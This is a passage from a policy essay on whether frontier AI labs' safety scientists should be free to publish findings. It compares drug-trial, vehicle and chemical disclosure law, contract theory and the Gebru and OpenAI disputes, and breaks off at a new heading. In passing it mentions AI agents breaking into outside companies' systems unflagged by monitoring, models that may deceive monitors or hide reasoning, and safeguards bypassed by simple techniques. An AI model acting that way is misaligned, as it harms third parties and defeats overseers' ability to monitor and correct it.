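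A few months can also matter. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it called the first model able to build sophisticated hacking tools on its own from start to finish. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that Anthropic gave the model only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months after the announcement, GLM-5.3 offered similar abilities to anyone, and simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts. Had Anthropic said nothing about what its model could do, the defenders would have lost most of their head start. Yet Anthropic gave them that head start by announcing the ability and sharing the model selectively, without giving its scientists any individual right to publish.

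By the time outsiders can study a model of a given strength, the lab often has a stronger one. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, but Anthropic was already selling Fable 5.2, which scored 368. A university team that found a fault typical of models at Kimi's level would be describing models weaker than the one Anthropic was selling.

The objection is strongest against results about what models of a given capability can do, such as whether they can design a working exploit, because outsiders will get these results within months by testing an open model. Outsiders can also study many general methods. In the case of the failing safeguard, a university team could build a safeguard of the same type around an open model, run it for many hours and see whether it weakens. The team would have to build its own because the open models' safeguards are poor. The Next Web's *Open-weight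 AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* cites a test by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or risky biology tasks it was set.

The objection is much weaker for findings about how a particular model behaves. Two models can score the same on an index and behave very differently, because different companies trained them on different data with different rewards. Studying Kimi will not show whether Claude hides its reasoning. Findings about training are even harder to reproduce, since developers seldom publish checkpoints. In 2023 EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, released 154 checkpoints for each model in its Pythia family, but the largest model had 12 billion parameters, a small fraction of the size of today's leading models.

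However good open models become, outsiders also cannot use them to learn what happened inside a company. No one could use an open model to discover that OpenAI's monitoring failed to flag what its agents did at Hugging Face, or who decided to leave the safeguards off. If OpenAI had kept such facts to itself, only a leak, a lawsuit or an investigator could have revealed them.

The labs' monopoly on information is therefore strongest for material that resembles an accident report and weakest for material that resembles a general scientific paper. This complicates the case for giving scientists a right to publish, because the usual remedy for hidden accidents is to require the company to report them.

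### The precedent of clinical trials

Drug companies had a similar monopoly over data, and medicine responded with the most developed rules on publishing unwelcome results. When a company has tested a drug on patients, others can get comparable data only by repeating the trial, at great expense and with risk to new patients. *Beyond Trial Registration* (Sim and Detmer, 2005) gives two examples that led to demands for reform. In 2004 GlaxoSmithKline paid $2.5 million to settle a lawsuit over suppressed trial results, which showed that its antidepressant paroxetine increased suicidal thinking in children. Critics also accused Merck and Pfizer of withholding evidence that a group of painkillers that included Merck's Vioxx raised the risk of heart disease.

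Medical journals acted first, in September 2004, when the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members include *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, announced that its journals would consider a new trial for publication only if the researchers had entered it in a public registry before enrolling patients. Registration creates a dated public record of the trial and what it was meant to measure, so anyone can notice when the results are missing, though it does not force anyone to publish them.

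Congress then passed the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007, which normally requires whoever is responsible for a covered trial to post a summary of its results on the government website ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of completing the trial. The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's statement of ethics for research on people, goes further. Since 2008 it has required registration before the first participant joins, and under its 2013 revision researchers have a duty to make their results public, including negative and inconclusive ones.

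Compliance has been poor. Researchers at Oxford examined the 4,209 trials that were due to report under the 2007 Act between early 2018 and September 2019. They found that 1,722 (40.9 percent) had met the one-year deadline and 63.8 percent had reported at any point. The median trial took 424 days, 59 more than the law allows, and compliance had not improved since July 2018. The researchers thought the likely cause was that regulators had not enforced the law. The odds of complying were about three times as high for commercial sponsors as for universities and other sponsors outside industry and the US government, and much higher for sponsors that ran many trials than for those that ran few.

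Many trial results still go unreported. On 30 March 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials whose results appeared to be missing or incomplete, and asked them to comply voluntarily. An internal FDA analysis found no results for 29.6 percent of the trials very probably covered by the reporting requirement, according to MedTech Intelligence. That is slightly below the 36 percent that the Oxford figures imply for 2019, but the two studies chose their trials differently. The FDA can fine violators up to $10,000 a day, according to RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, but its commissioner, Marty Makary, complained that companies "far too often" suppressed unfavourable results.

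The law also covers less than it seems to. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found 1,468 overdue trials without posted results in October 2020, only four of which it counted as violations of the American law. A court had recently extended the law to older trials, so the true number of violations was probably higher. According to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*, the reporting rules do not apply to most of the more than 500,000 studies on the site. Phase 1 trials, in which researchers first give a new drug to a small number of people, are exempt. Companies seeking a drug's first approval can also get permission to delay reporting.

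These exceptions matter for the comparison with AI because an unreleased model is most like a drug still in early trials, the stage at which US law requires the least disclosure. The precedent supports a duty to publish tests of a product that is on sale or soon will be, but it gives much weaker support to a duty to publish every worrying result from inside the laboratory.

### Whether every firm would owe the same

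A critic can object that the argument applies equally to ordinary firms, since a bank's risk analyst and a chip maker's chemist also know things that outsiders cannot see. If exclusive knowledge created a duty to publish, no firm could keep trade secrets, and the duty would not be specific to AI labs.

Society already accepts a narrower duty to disclose in several industries. American carmakers must tell the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, within five working days of determining that a vehicle has a safety defect. They must then notify owners and fix the fault for free. After a series of fatal crashes involving Firestone tyres on Ford vehicles, Congress passed a law in 2000 that also made manufacturers report regularly on deaths, injuries and other warning signs, before anyone has established a defect.

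The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 also requires chemical companies to inform the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) immediately when they obtain information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a substance presents a substantial risk to health or the environment. In 2005 DuPont agreed to a $16.5 million settlement over the EPA's claims that it had withheld information about PFOA, a chemical used to make Teflon.

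So the critic is right that the argument reaches well beyond AI, but its conclusion is fairly ordinary. A company that alone knows of a serious danger to others must tell somebody who can act on it. The company can still keep its trade secrets, because the duty covers dangers and the report usually goes to a regulator. On this view, exclusive access gives frontier labs the same obligation that carmakers and chemical companies have had for decades, not a heavier one. The AI industry is catching up: according to The Straits Times, President Trump's AI task force said on 9 October 2026 that developers must report security incidents involving their models.

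Those who think labs owe more can argue that outsiders have a harder time checking them than checking other firms. A regulator can buy a car and crash it, and a toxicologist can test a bottle of solvent, but neither can test a model that a company uses without selling. Police and insurers also record crashes on public roads, whereas a model may deceive its monitors on a company's own computers without leaving any trace outside. These differences are good reasons to demand earlier and fuller reports from labs than from carmakers, but they do not by themselves explain why a scientist should be the one to publish them.

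### From the firm to its scientists

The car and chemical laws put the main duty on the company. For clinical trials, the duty falls on the "responsible party", which is usually the sponsor, though the sponsor can name the lead researcher instead. A drug company can comply with the 2007 Act by posting tables that its lawyers have checked, while forbidding the scientist who ran the trial to write about it. The argument therefore needs another premise to get from a lab's duty to publish to its scientists' right to publish.

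The Declaration of Helsinki suggests an argument for a researcher's right to publish, because it gives the researcher her own duty to do so. If she must publish, an employer who forbids it is making her do wrong, and she has a claim to the freedom she needs to do her duty. However, the duty exists partly because participants in medical research accepted a risk so that others could learn something, and burying the results wastes their sacrifice. Most tests of an AI model have no participants. The companies that the labs' agents broke into were harmed by a test they hadn't consented to, and they have a strong claim to learn what happened, but the lab could tell them without publishing.

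Medical journals protected scientists more directly. In 2001 the same committee of editors announced that its journals would not publish studies in which the sponsor had sole control of the data or could withhold publication. A university researcher could cite this policy when refusing to sign a contract that gave a drug company a veto over publication. The journals had this leverage because companies need published trials to persuade doctors to prescribe their drugs. AI conferences have much less, since a lab can sell its model without publishing a peer-reviewed paper.

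Another possible premise is that only the scientist can reveal that the company has broken its duty. In medicine, outsiders can use the registry to see which results are missing, but no public register lists the tests that an AI lab has started, so outsiders can't tell when managers withhold a result. The researchers who left OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 have said that safety staff see risks first, and a duty on the company achieves little if their warnings go no further than their manager.

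A company that must report any fault it determines to be a defect has a reason to avoid making that determination. General Motors is an example. Some of its engineers knew for about a decade that a faulty ignition switch could shut off a moving car and disable its airbags, but the company did not recall the cars until 2014. GM's own compensation fund linked the fault to 124 deaths. Federal investigators found a 2008 training presentation that advised staff to avoid writing "defect" and to say instead that a part "does not perform to design".

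The GM case is a strong argument for letting an engineer go over her managers' heads, but a weaker one for letting her publish. Congress responded in 2015 by offering employees of car companies a share of the penalties when their information led to a large enough fine. In 2021 the regulator awarded more than $24 million to Kim Gwang-ho, a former Hyundai engineer who had taken his evidence to the authorities. In 1978 the EPA interpreted the chemical law's reporting duty as covering individual employees who could appreciate the significance of what they knew. An employee fulfils that duty by reporting to the company, provided that the company has a proper procedure for passing such reports to the agency. Both approaches get the information out of the firm without giving anyone a right to publish.

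Defenders of publication must therefore also argue that telling an official is not enough. They could say that officials lack the expertise to judge the evidence, or that other labs need the details to fix the same fault in their own models. The second reason is stronger in the case of the failing safeguard, because a confidential report to a regulator does not by itself help a rival lab whose safeguard has the same weakness.

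Even a scientist who is free to publish may not do so. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* found that, of 1,091 trials completed between 2014 and 2017, 58 percent had some results public within two years and 81 percent within five. Sponsors may have controlled some of the missing results, but 69 percent of the trials had a single site, and university researchers usually have more freedom to publish than a company's staff. Writing up a disappointing trial takes months and does little for a career. To address unreported trials in general, Goldacre (2015), in *How to Get All Trials Reported*, proposed audits and individual accountability, which would add to researchers' obligations, not their rights. A safety researcher at a lab has even less time to write, because the next model is always close. If she had only a right to publish, the public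 would depend on her willingness to stop and use it.

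## The view that research belongs to the firm and the contract settles the matter

Some people think a safety finding belongs to the company that paid for it, and that the scientist gave up any claim to publish it when she signed her contract. They don't think a lab's public mission or its exclusive access to its models changes this much.

### The case for the firm

A safety scientist can run her experiments only because the lab has trained a model, bought the computers it runs on and hired engineers to keep it working. She is paid whether or not the experiments succeed, while the shareholders lose their money if the company fails. Because the shareholders bear the cost and the risk, they should decide, through the managers, what happens to the results.

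John Locke argued that people come to own things by working on them, but he thought that the product of hired labour belonged to the employer. In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) he counted "the turfs my servant has cut" as his own property. The US Supreme Court reasoned similarly about government staff in *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), in which a prosecutor complained that his superiors had punished him for a memo he wrote as part of his job. The Court held that the First Amendment's protection of free speech did not cover the memo, because the employer was only controlling work it had commissioned. The justices left open whether the same applied to academic scholarship. The First Amendment binds only the government, so a scientist at a private lab cannot invoke it against her employer.

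The scientist also agreed to the terms. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that people are entitled to whatever they get through voluntary exchange, provided the holdings they started from were just. A recruit with a doctorate in machine learning can usually choose among several good jobs, including university posts where she could publish everything. If she takes the lab's offer, she presumably prefers its salary, computers and colleagues to the freedom to publish. A law that let her publish anyway would let her keep a freedom she had already exchanged for those benefits.

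Holders of this view can also answer the argument from exclusive access by saying that the lab took nothing from the public when it built a model nobody else had. If the lab studies the model and keeps the results secret, outsiders know as much as they would have if it had never done the study. This is a good answer for a model that stays in the laboratory, but it is much weaker once the lab sells the model or its agents break into other people's computers, because the secret then concerns a risk that outsiders bear.

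Research belongs to the firm only in part. The firm owns the draft and usually the data, but copyright does not cover facts, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Feist v. Rural* (1991). To keep a fact secret, the firm must rely on a contract or on trade secret law, which protects only information that others could profit from knowing. A description of how a safeguard works easily meets this test. Its failure after six hours may also qualify, since a rival could save money by not copying the design, but a firm that only wants to hide the failure from its customers has a weak claim. To keep embarrassing results secret, the firm therefore relies mostly on the confidentiality agreement, which usually covers far more than trade secrets.

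Consent also binds investors. Anthropic put its duty to balance profit against its public purpose on the cover of its stock filing, so anyone who bought the shares accepted that duty.

### What scientists will give up in order to publish

Scott Stern's "Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?" (2004) is the best-known test of whether scientists accept lower pay in exchange for the freedom to publish. It compares different job offers to the same person, because abler scientists tend to get both higher pay and more freedom, which would make a simple comparison of salaries at open and secretive firms misleading. Williams (2015) explains the study in detail in *Scientific workforce*, a set of lecture notes for an MIT economics course.

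Stern expected two effects to pull in opposite directions. Scientists may enjoy taking part in open science and accept less money for it. But firms that take part may also become more productive, and scientists may bargain for a share of the gain. In simplified notation, his model gives these wages:

- in a job without scientific freedom: *q* × *b*
- in a job with it: *q* × *b* + *q* × (*k* × *s* − *t*)

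Here *q* is the scientist's ability, *b* is what each unit of ability is worth to any firm, *s* is the extra worth open science adds, *k* is the fraction of *s* the scientist gets, and *t* is how much she values the freedom. The open job pays less whenever *t* is larger than *k* × *s*.

Stern surveyed biologists who were finishing their first postdoctoral job at leading universities and medical centres. For each job offer, he recorded the salary, whether the employer allowed publication, how strongly it encouraged it, and whether the biologist could continue existing projects. The main sample was small, with 164 offers to 66 people. When Stern compared offers without accounting for who received them, the more scientific jobs paid slightly more, though the difference was not statistically significant. When he compared offers to the same person, the more scientific jobs paid less. He estimated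 a difference of −0.19 in the logarithm of salary, which Williams rounds to a 20 percent discount. The exact conversion is about 17 percent, or $17,000 on a salary of $100,000. The pattern held when Stern excluded academic jobs.

Williams notes that the result depends on the offers being equally serious and on the scientific jobs not differing in unmeasured ways that affect research productivity. Stern checked the first assumption by comparing accepted offers with rejected ones, and found them similar.

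Philippe Aghion, Mathias Dewatripont and Jeremy Stein built on Stern's finding in a 2008 model of why firms pay more than universities. A university that lets scientists choose their work can pay them *R*, the least they would accept. A firm that directs their work must pay *R* + (1 − *p*)*z*, where *z* is how much they dislike work they would not have chosen and *p* is the chance that they would have chosen the assigned work anyway. The model concerns the choice of projects, but the same reasoning applies to publication. On this account the salary already includes a payment for control, so a scientist who later demands that control back is asking the firm to pay for it without having it.

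Scientists differ a great deal in how much they care about publishing. In *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, Sauermann and Roach (2014) surveyed more than 1,900 doctoral candidates in science and engineering. Over a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would have given up publishing without extra pay, while some candidates would not have given it up at almost any price. For *The Price of Silence*, they had earlier asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest salary each would accept in jobs that differed only in the opportunity to publish. Abler scientists wanted more money to give it up. Sauermann and Roach conclude that a firm could keep its results secret cheaply by hiring people who do not care about publishing, but would probably get a less able staff.

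Believers in free contract see this sorting as a success, because researchers who want to publish go to labs that let them. But the most secretive labs then have the scientists who mind secrecy least, so the public may have the least chance of learning about a danger from those labs.

We can learn little from these studies about how much AI researchers are now paid for not publishing. Stern measured basic salary, whereas a large part of the pay at a frontier lab comes as shares. Pay is also very high for reasons unrelated to publication, such as how few people can train these models. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Repeating Stern's study would require scientists who held offers from both an open and a secretive frontier lab, and there are few frontier labs. High pay also doesn't prove that recruits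 have given up their concern for the public in exchange for money. Mills (2026) reported in an August *Scoop* that Anthropic asks job candidates a blunt question about money because Dario Amodei worries that people are joining for the wrong reasons. A lab that wants staff who care about its mission cannot easily argue that their salaries settle any conflict with it.

Even if the wage premium were measured perfectly, it would compensate only the scientist for her silence, and not those most affected by it, such as a hospital that relies on a safeguard she knows to be faulty.

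### Whether the choice is free

Frontier AI researchers have few potential employers. The New York City Council called Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI unit to a hearing in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Amazon, France's Mistral and several Chinese companies also train large models, though their best open-weight models trail the leading American ones. Five employers are enough to compete fiercely on salary, but they have not competed much on publication, since Google and Meta tightened their review and OpenAI came to prefer blog posts.

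Moving to a more open rival would not help the scientist whose safeguard fails. She signed the contract before she knew what she would find. If she moves, she loses access to the model, must leave her data behind and remains bound by her confidentiality agreement. The new employer would let her publish her next finding but not this one. A company can also tighten its review after she joins, as DeepMind did, leaving her only the choice to accept the change or quit.

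Leaving is harder for some researchers than for others. Staff usually earn their shares over several years and forfeit any unvested ones when they leave. A scientist on an H-1B visa who leaves her job normally has 60 days to find another or change her immigration status before she must leave the United States. California voids nearly all clauses that stop people from joining a competitor, but in Britain, where DeepMind has its headquarters, courts enforce reasonable ones.

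In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished leaving an organisation from staying and complaining. He noted that when an organisation's output affects everybody, people who leave still have to live with it. He thought members of such an organisation should sometimes resign in protest and then oppose it from outside.

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had worked on the early stages of training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned and that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. By 13 September they had 169 million views, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's announcement that he was resigning from OpenAI, according to paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026). Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit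 saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making models behave as intended, replied that Coxon was correct. Amodei said that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

BNN Bloomberg's *'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) describes a broader reaction than earlier warnings by lab staff had produced, including statements from lawmakers who rarely press for AI rules. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development. Senator Ted Cruz pointed to a bill he was writing with John Thune, the Senate majority leader, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. But Thune had said in July that he had been working on that legislation "for quite a while", so Coxon drew attention to it but did not prompt it. The public was also already worried, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had broken into outside systems that summer.

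Supporters of freedom of contract can fairly cite this case. Coxon disliked what his employer was doing, left, and had far more influence than a conference paper would have. Leaving cost him money, but a limited amount. He told Mills (2026), in a September *Scoop*, that he had spent only four months at Anthropic and left two months before any of his shares there vested, though he still held shares in OpenAI.

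However, Coxon could speak without disclosing a secret because he was expressing an opinion, not revealing a safety finding. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of rivals, but feared it would cut corners under pressure later. If the scientist with the failing safeguard resigned, she could say she was worried, but her confidentiality agreement would still stop her from saying which safeguard fails and after how many hours. She also could not count on having Coxon's audience, as the comparison with Leike shows.

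Resigning lets researchers speak out only if they are free to speak after they leave. For several years OpenAI made speaking out very expensive. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing staff were asked to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. She wrote that even acknowledging the agreement would violate it, and that anyone who refused to sign could lose all their vested shares, probably worth millions of dollars (quoted in Willison, 2024). AllSides' *Leaked OpenAI documents reveal aggressive tactics toward former employees* (2024) reports that staff also had little time to decide. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, believed he was giving up about 85 percent of his family's wealth.

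Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he had not known about the provision, according to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Vox then obtained company documents that contained the threat and bore the signatures of Altman and other executives, as Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reported. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the provision dated from 2019, according to Neowin's *OpenAI reportedly threatened ex-employees of their vested equity if they criticize publicly*. Within days, the company said it was releasing former staff from the agreements and would not cancel vested shares.

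Someone who thinks contracts should settle the matter has good reason to condemn these terms. Staff had already earned the shares under the bargain they made when they joined, and OpenAI threatened to take them back unless they gave up something more. The secrecy was worse, because recruits could not judge what they might lose by leaving if former staff could not tell them about the agreement. Press coverage ended the practice before any court ruled on it. Staff were still less free than the change suggested, since one former employee noted that the papers he had signed on joining continued to restrict what he could say.

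### Where contracts already give way

American courts may refuse to enforce a promise when a public interest clearly outweighs the interest in enforcing it. Lawmakers and regulators have also written specific exceptions that employees cannot sign away.

A 2011 US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule bars anyone from impeding a person from reporting a possible breach of securities law to its staff, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In 2015 the SEC fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 for warning witnesses in internal investigations that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the matter without permission from its lawyers, although the SEC had found no case in which KBR stopped someone from reporting. In 2023 the investment firm D. E. Shaw paid $10 million over similar restrictions, and in 2024 whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's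 agreements under the same rule. Anthropic now sells shares to the public. If one of its scientists believed the company had misled investors about a safeguard, she could take her evidence to the SEC whatever her contract said.

The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives a similar immunity. A worker who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, is not criminally or civilly liable under trade secret law. She may also include the secret in a lawsuit document filed under seal. An employer that does not mention this immunity in its confidentiality agreement with a worker loses the right to collect extra damages and legal fees from that worker.

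These exceptions are a problem for the view that consent always settles the matter, but not for a view that makes an exception for crime. Both exceptions protect reports of lawbreaking to people who will keep them confidential, and a model can be dangerous without its developer having broken any law. Some newer statutes give broader protection to AI workers who report danger, but neither they nor the exceptions give a scientist permission to publish.

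The Synthroid affair shows what can happen when no exception applies. In 1987 the maker of Synthroid, the leading American drug for an underactive thyroid, paid Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, to compare the drug with cheaper versions. The contract forbade her to publish without the company's written consent. By the end of 1990 she had found that Synthroid and three competitors were interchangeable for most patients, and she later estimated that switching could save Americans $356 million a year.

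Boots, which had bought the drug's original maker, spent the following years attacking the study. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* accepted Dong's paper and was about to print it in January 1995 when she withdrew it, because Boots had invoked the contract and the university's lawyers had told her they would not defend her if the company sued. A Boots scientist then published his own analysis of her data, which reached the opposite conclusion. The *Wall Street Journal* exposed the affair in 1996, and the FDA objected to the company's conduct. Knoll, which had taken over the drug, stopped blocking publication, and the journal published the paper in April 1997. Knoll later agreed to pay 37 states about $42 million.

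Boots had a strong position by the standards of free contract, because Dong had signed the clause and the company had paid for the work. But patients and insurers, who had signed nothing, overpaid for years. The case is milder than one involving a dangerous AI model, since the suppressed result was mostly about money. It was also easier to put right, because Dong worked for a university and anyone else could buy and test the cheaper drugs.

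### Laws that make a company speak

A legislature could override the contract by ordering labs to publish their safety findings. In the United States, the companies would probably object that the First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as restrict it.

The Supreme Court applied this principle to a company in *Pacific Gas & Electric v. Public Utilities Commission* (1986). California's regulator had ordered the utility to include a consumer group's newsletter with some of its bills, and the Court struck the order down. Two years later, in *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind*, it struck down a law that required professional fundraisers to tell donors what share of past donations had reached the charities. The Court held that forced statements of fact burden speech just as forced opinions do, rejecting the state's argument that it was only requiring facts.

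There is an important exception for commerce. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, and the Court allowed the state to require him to add that they might owe court costs. A government may therefore make advertisers give "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about their services if the rule is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unduly burdensome. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court refused to apply the exception to a California law that made pregnancy centres post a notice about state-funded services, including abortion, because the notice did not concern the centres' own services and abortion is a controversial subject.

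Lower courts have disagreed about how far the exception reaches. In 2014 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that the exception covers purposes other than preventing deception, and upheld country-of-origin labels on meat. In 2024 the appeals court for the western states blocked a California requirement that online companies write reports for the state on whether their services might expose children to harmful material. It thought the requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it forced companies to give opinions on a disputed subject.

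A law that made labs publish their models' scores on a standard test would therefore have a fair chance of surviving in court. A duty to publish a scientist's judgement that a model may be deceiving its monitors would be much more vulnerable, because the company might sincerely disagree. Still, the objection cannot be as broad as companies might like. The law already requires drug makers to post trial results and listed firms to publish their accounts, and nobody seriously expects the courts to abolish those duties.

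A rule that only bars retaliation largely avoids the problem of compelled speech. The scientist speaks in her own name, the company doesn't have to say anything, and the government regulates only what the company does to her, such as dismissing her, suing her or cancelling her shares. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that made universities give military recruiters the same access as other employers or lose federal funds. The law schools had argued that this forced them to endorse the military's policy of excluding openly gay people, which they opposed. The Court held that the law regulated what the schools did and left them free to say what they liked about the policy. A lab could likewise publish a rebuttal of its scientist's paper on the same day. The lab would have a stronger case against the rule if it also had to lend the paper its name or provide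 computers and staff time for the work.

The firm would still have a property argument. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property under the Fifth Amendment, so the government may have to pay compensation if it destroys one. The case concerned data that pesticide makers had submitted to the EPA. Disclosure could require compensation for data that Monsanto had submitted under a legal promise of confidentiality, but not for data it submitted after Congress changed the rules, because by then it knew the terms when it applied to sell its products. A publication right that covered only future research and let the employer remove trade secrets would fit fairly well within this ruling. In the case of the failing safeguard, the lab could cut the description of how the safeguard works. Whether the lab could also cut the statement that the safeguard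 fails after six hours would depend on whether a court accepted the failure itself as a trade secret.

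## The view that managers must answer for what the company publishes

On this view, managers must be able to check a safety paper before publication, and to stop it if it is wrong, because the company has to answer for it. This argument doesn't depend on the company owning the finding. Most readers take a paper with the company's name on it as the company's own statement. If the paper is false or breaks a law, customers and regulators will complain to the company, and a court may order the company to pay. The scientist will rarely pay anything, and California requires employers to cover necessary losses that staff incur in doing their jobs.

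This argument gives managers less power than ownership would, because an owner may refuse a paper for any reason or none, while a manager who relies on accountability has to name the harm she would answer for. Some harms justify much more control than others.

### What the company answers for

Anthropic took on a new legal risk when it listed its shares in November 2026. Under the SEC's Rule 10b-5, investors can sue a company that knowingly or recklessly misleads them about something a reasonable investor would think important. The rule can cover statements that weren't addressed to investors. In *In re Carter-Wallace* (1998), a federal appeals court held that it could cover advertisements for an epilepsy drug in medical journals, because analysts might use them to value the company. It could cover a technical paper about an AI safeguard for the same reason.

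However, a candid paper does not give investors the false reassurance that the rule punishes. If a scientist truthfully reports that a safeguard fails after six hours, the share price may drop, but investors have a claim only if the company had earlier misled them, for example by calling the safeguard reliable. Managers who cut the failure from the paper may make a claim more likely. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that silence alone does not violate the rule's ban on misleading statements, but that a half-truth can. A paper that praises a safeguard's design and omits its known failure comes close to a half-truth.

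California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, has a similar effect. It forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. Neither law gives a company much reason to block an accurate paper. A listed company still needs advance notice of such a paper, so it can stop staff who have read the draft from trading on it and can tell the market on the day it appears.

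Lawsuits expose the company more broadly. Under the US federal rules of evidence, an opponent can use an employee's statement against the company if it concerned her work and she made it while employed there, so lawyers worry about single words. Reuters' *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020) describes a Google study showing that language models can reproduce their training data, including a page from a Harry Potter novel. The draft explained how this might infringe copyright or violate European privacy law, but Google published the study without those passages.

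According to Reuters' *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021), one of the authors, Nicholas Carlini, later emailed hundreds of colleagues that the lawyers had changed "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks". They had also made the authors delete references to Google technology, the words "breach" and "sensitive", and the finding that the model leaked copyrighted content. Google denied that its lawyers were trying to control the tone and said they had found legal terms used inaccurately.

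Google has a fair point about "breach", which has a legal meaning that a computer scientist may get wrong. "Concerns" has no such meaning, and the authors had observed the leaked text themselves. The edits also protected Google less than they seemed to, because the other side in a lawsuit can often obtain drafts and emails, including an email in which a scientist complains about the lawyers.

Factual error is the best ground for review, and Google had a good example. In February 2021 Jeff Dean complained at a staff meeting about research that cited data "off by close to a factor of a hundred" while ignoring better figures. He was almost certainly referring to Gebru's paper, which repeated a 2019 estimate that researchers had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide by using an automated search to design a language model. In April 2021 David Patterson, Dean and other Google researchers calculated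 that the true figure was about 3.2 tonnes, 88 times lower. The 2019 estimate had assumed less efficient equipment than Google's and misjudged how the search worked. Gebru defended the citation, telling Reuters that many of Google's peer institutions had cited the same work.

The estimate was still in the paper when a conference published it in March 2021, so academic peer review had missed something Google's engineers knew. But one of those engineers could have fixed the problem by changing a number and adding a sentence. The example is much better support for a company's right to correct a paper than for a right to withdraw it.

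Privacy gives managers a firm claim to review papers, because publication often puts someone other than the company or the scientist at risk. Safety researchers learn much of what they know about model misbehavior from users' conversations, and European regulators can fine a company up to 4 percent of its worldwide turnover for mishandling personal data. A paper on an incident may also identify the engineer who left a safeguard off. Carlini and his co-authors blacked out the personal details their model had revealed and asked the person in their main example for permission to use it. A reviewer can check for precautions like these, and removing a name seldom changes a paper's findings.

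Security staff may know that a passage would reveal how the company's monitors work or expose an unfixed flaw in another firm's software. The scientist could easily miss either problem, so these staff need to see the paper and sometimes delay it.

### Google and Timnit Gebru

Google justified its order to withdraw Gebru's paper by citing the paper's late submission and its quality. In the email that Platformer published, Dean wrote that the paper ignored research on making large models more efficient and less biased.

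In reply to the complaint about lateness, Gebru said the company had known about the paper for months. She had told the public relations and policy teams before she began writing, and over the next two months they only asked her for updates. She had also told Dean about it in October 2020, according to a *Wired* passage quoted in Language Log's *Stochastic parrots*.

Simonite (2021), in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, gives the fullest account of the last two weeks. Megan Kacholia, the executive who ordered Gebru to retract the paper, told her that product leaders and others had found it unacceptable, and that she could remove the Google authors' names instead. According to Gebru's notes on the confidential objections, the reviewers complained that the paper treated some topics "casually" and painted too bleak a picture, and said Google had engineered its own uses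 of language models to avoid the problems the paper described. They suggested no specific edits.

Gebru wrote a six-page response. She told MIT Technology Review (2020) that she had expected the company to water the paper down, as it had earlier results, and kept asking whether it wanted her to add a section or remove one. Kacholia asked her to confirm that she had withdrawn the paper or taken the names off. Gebru then offered to remove her own name if Google told her who had reviewed the paper and how, and set up a more transparent process for future papers. Otherwise, she said, she would leave once her team was stable. She also emailed a group for women at Google, accusing the company of "silencing marginalized voices". Kacholia rejected the offer, ended Gebru's employment at once and said the email was inconsistent with a manager's role.

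Gebru, who is Black, also accused Google of reviewing her work differently because of her identity. Nearly 2,700 employees signed a letter supporting her. In February 2021 Google fired Margaret Mitchell, who had led the team with Gebru, for moving confidential files out of the company. Mitchell said she did so to raise concerns about discrimination and Gebru's dismissal. The paper came out without any Google affiliation and with "Shmargaret Shmitchell" among its authors.

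CNN's *Google rethinks how it handles ‘sensitive’ employee exits* reports that Dean later wrote that the company should have handled Gebru's exit with more sensitivity. He also told staff that the "sensitive topics" review "is and was confusing" and asked Zoubin Ghahramani, a senior research director, to clarify the rules. Google began testing a questionnaire to sort papers by risk and said most would need no extra vetting. As Reuters described them, these changes made the procedure easier to follow but left the decision with managers.

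### OpenAI and its three safety researchers

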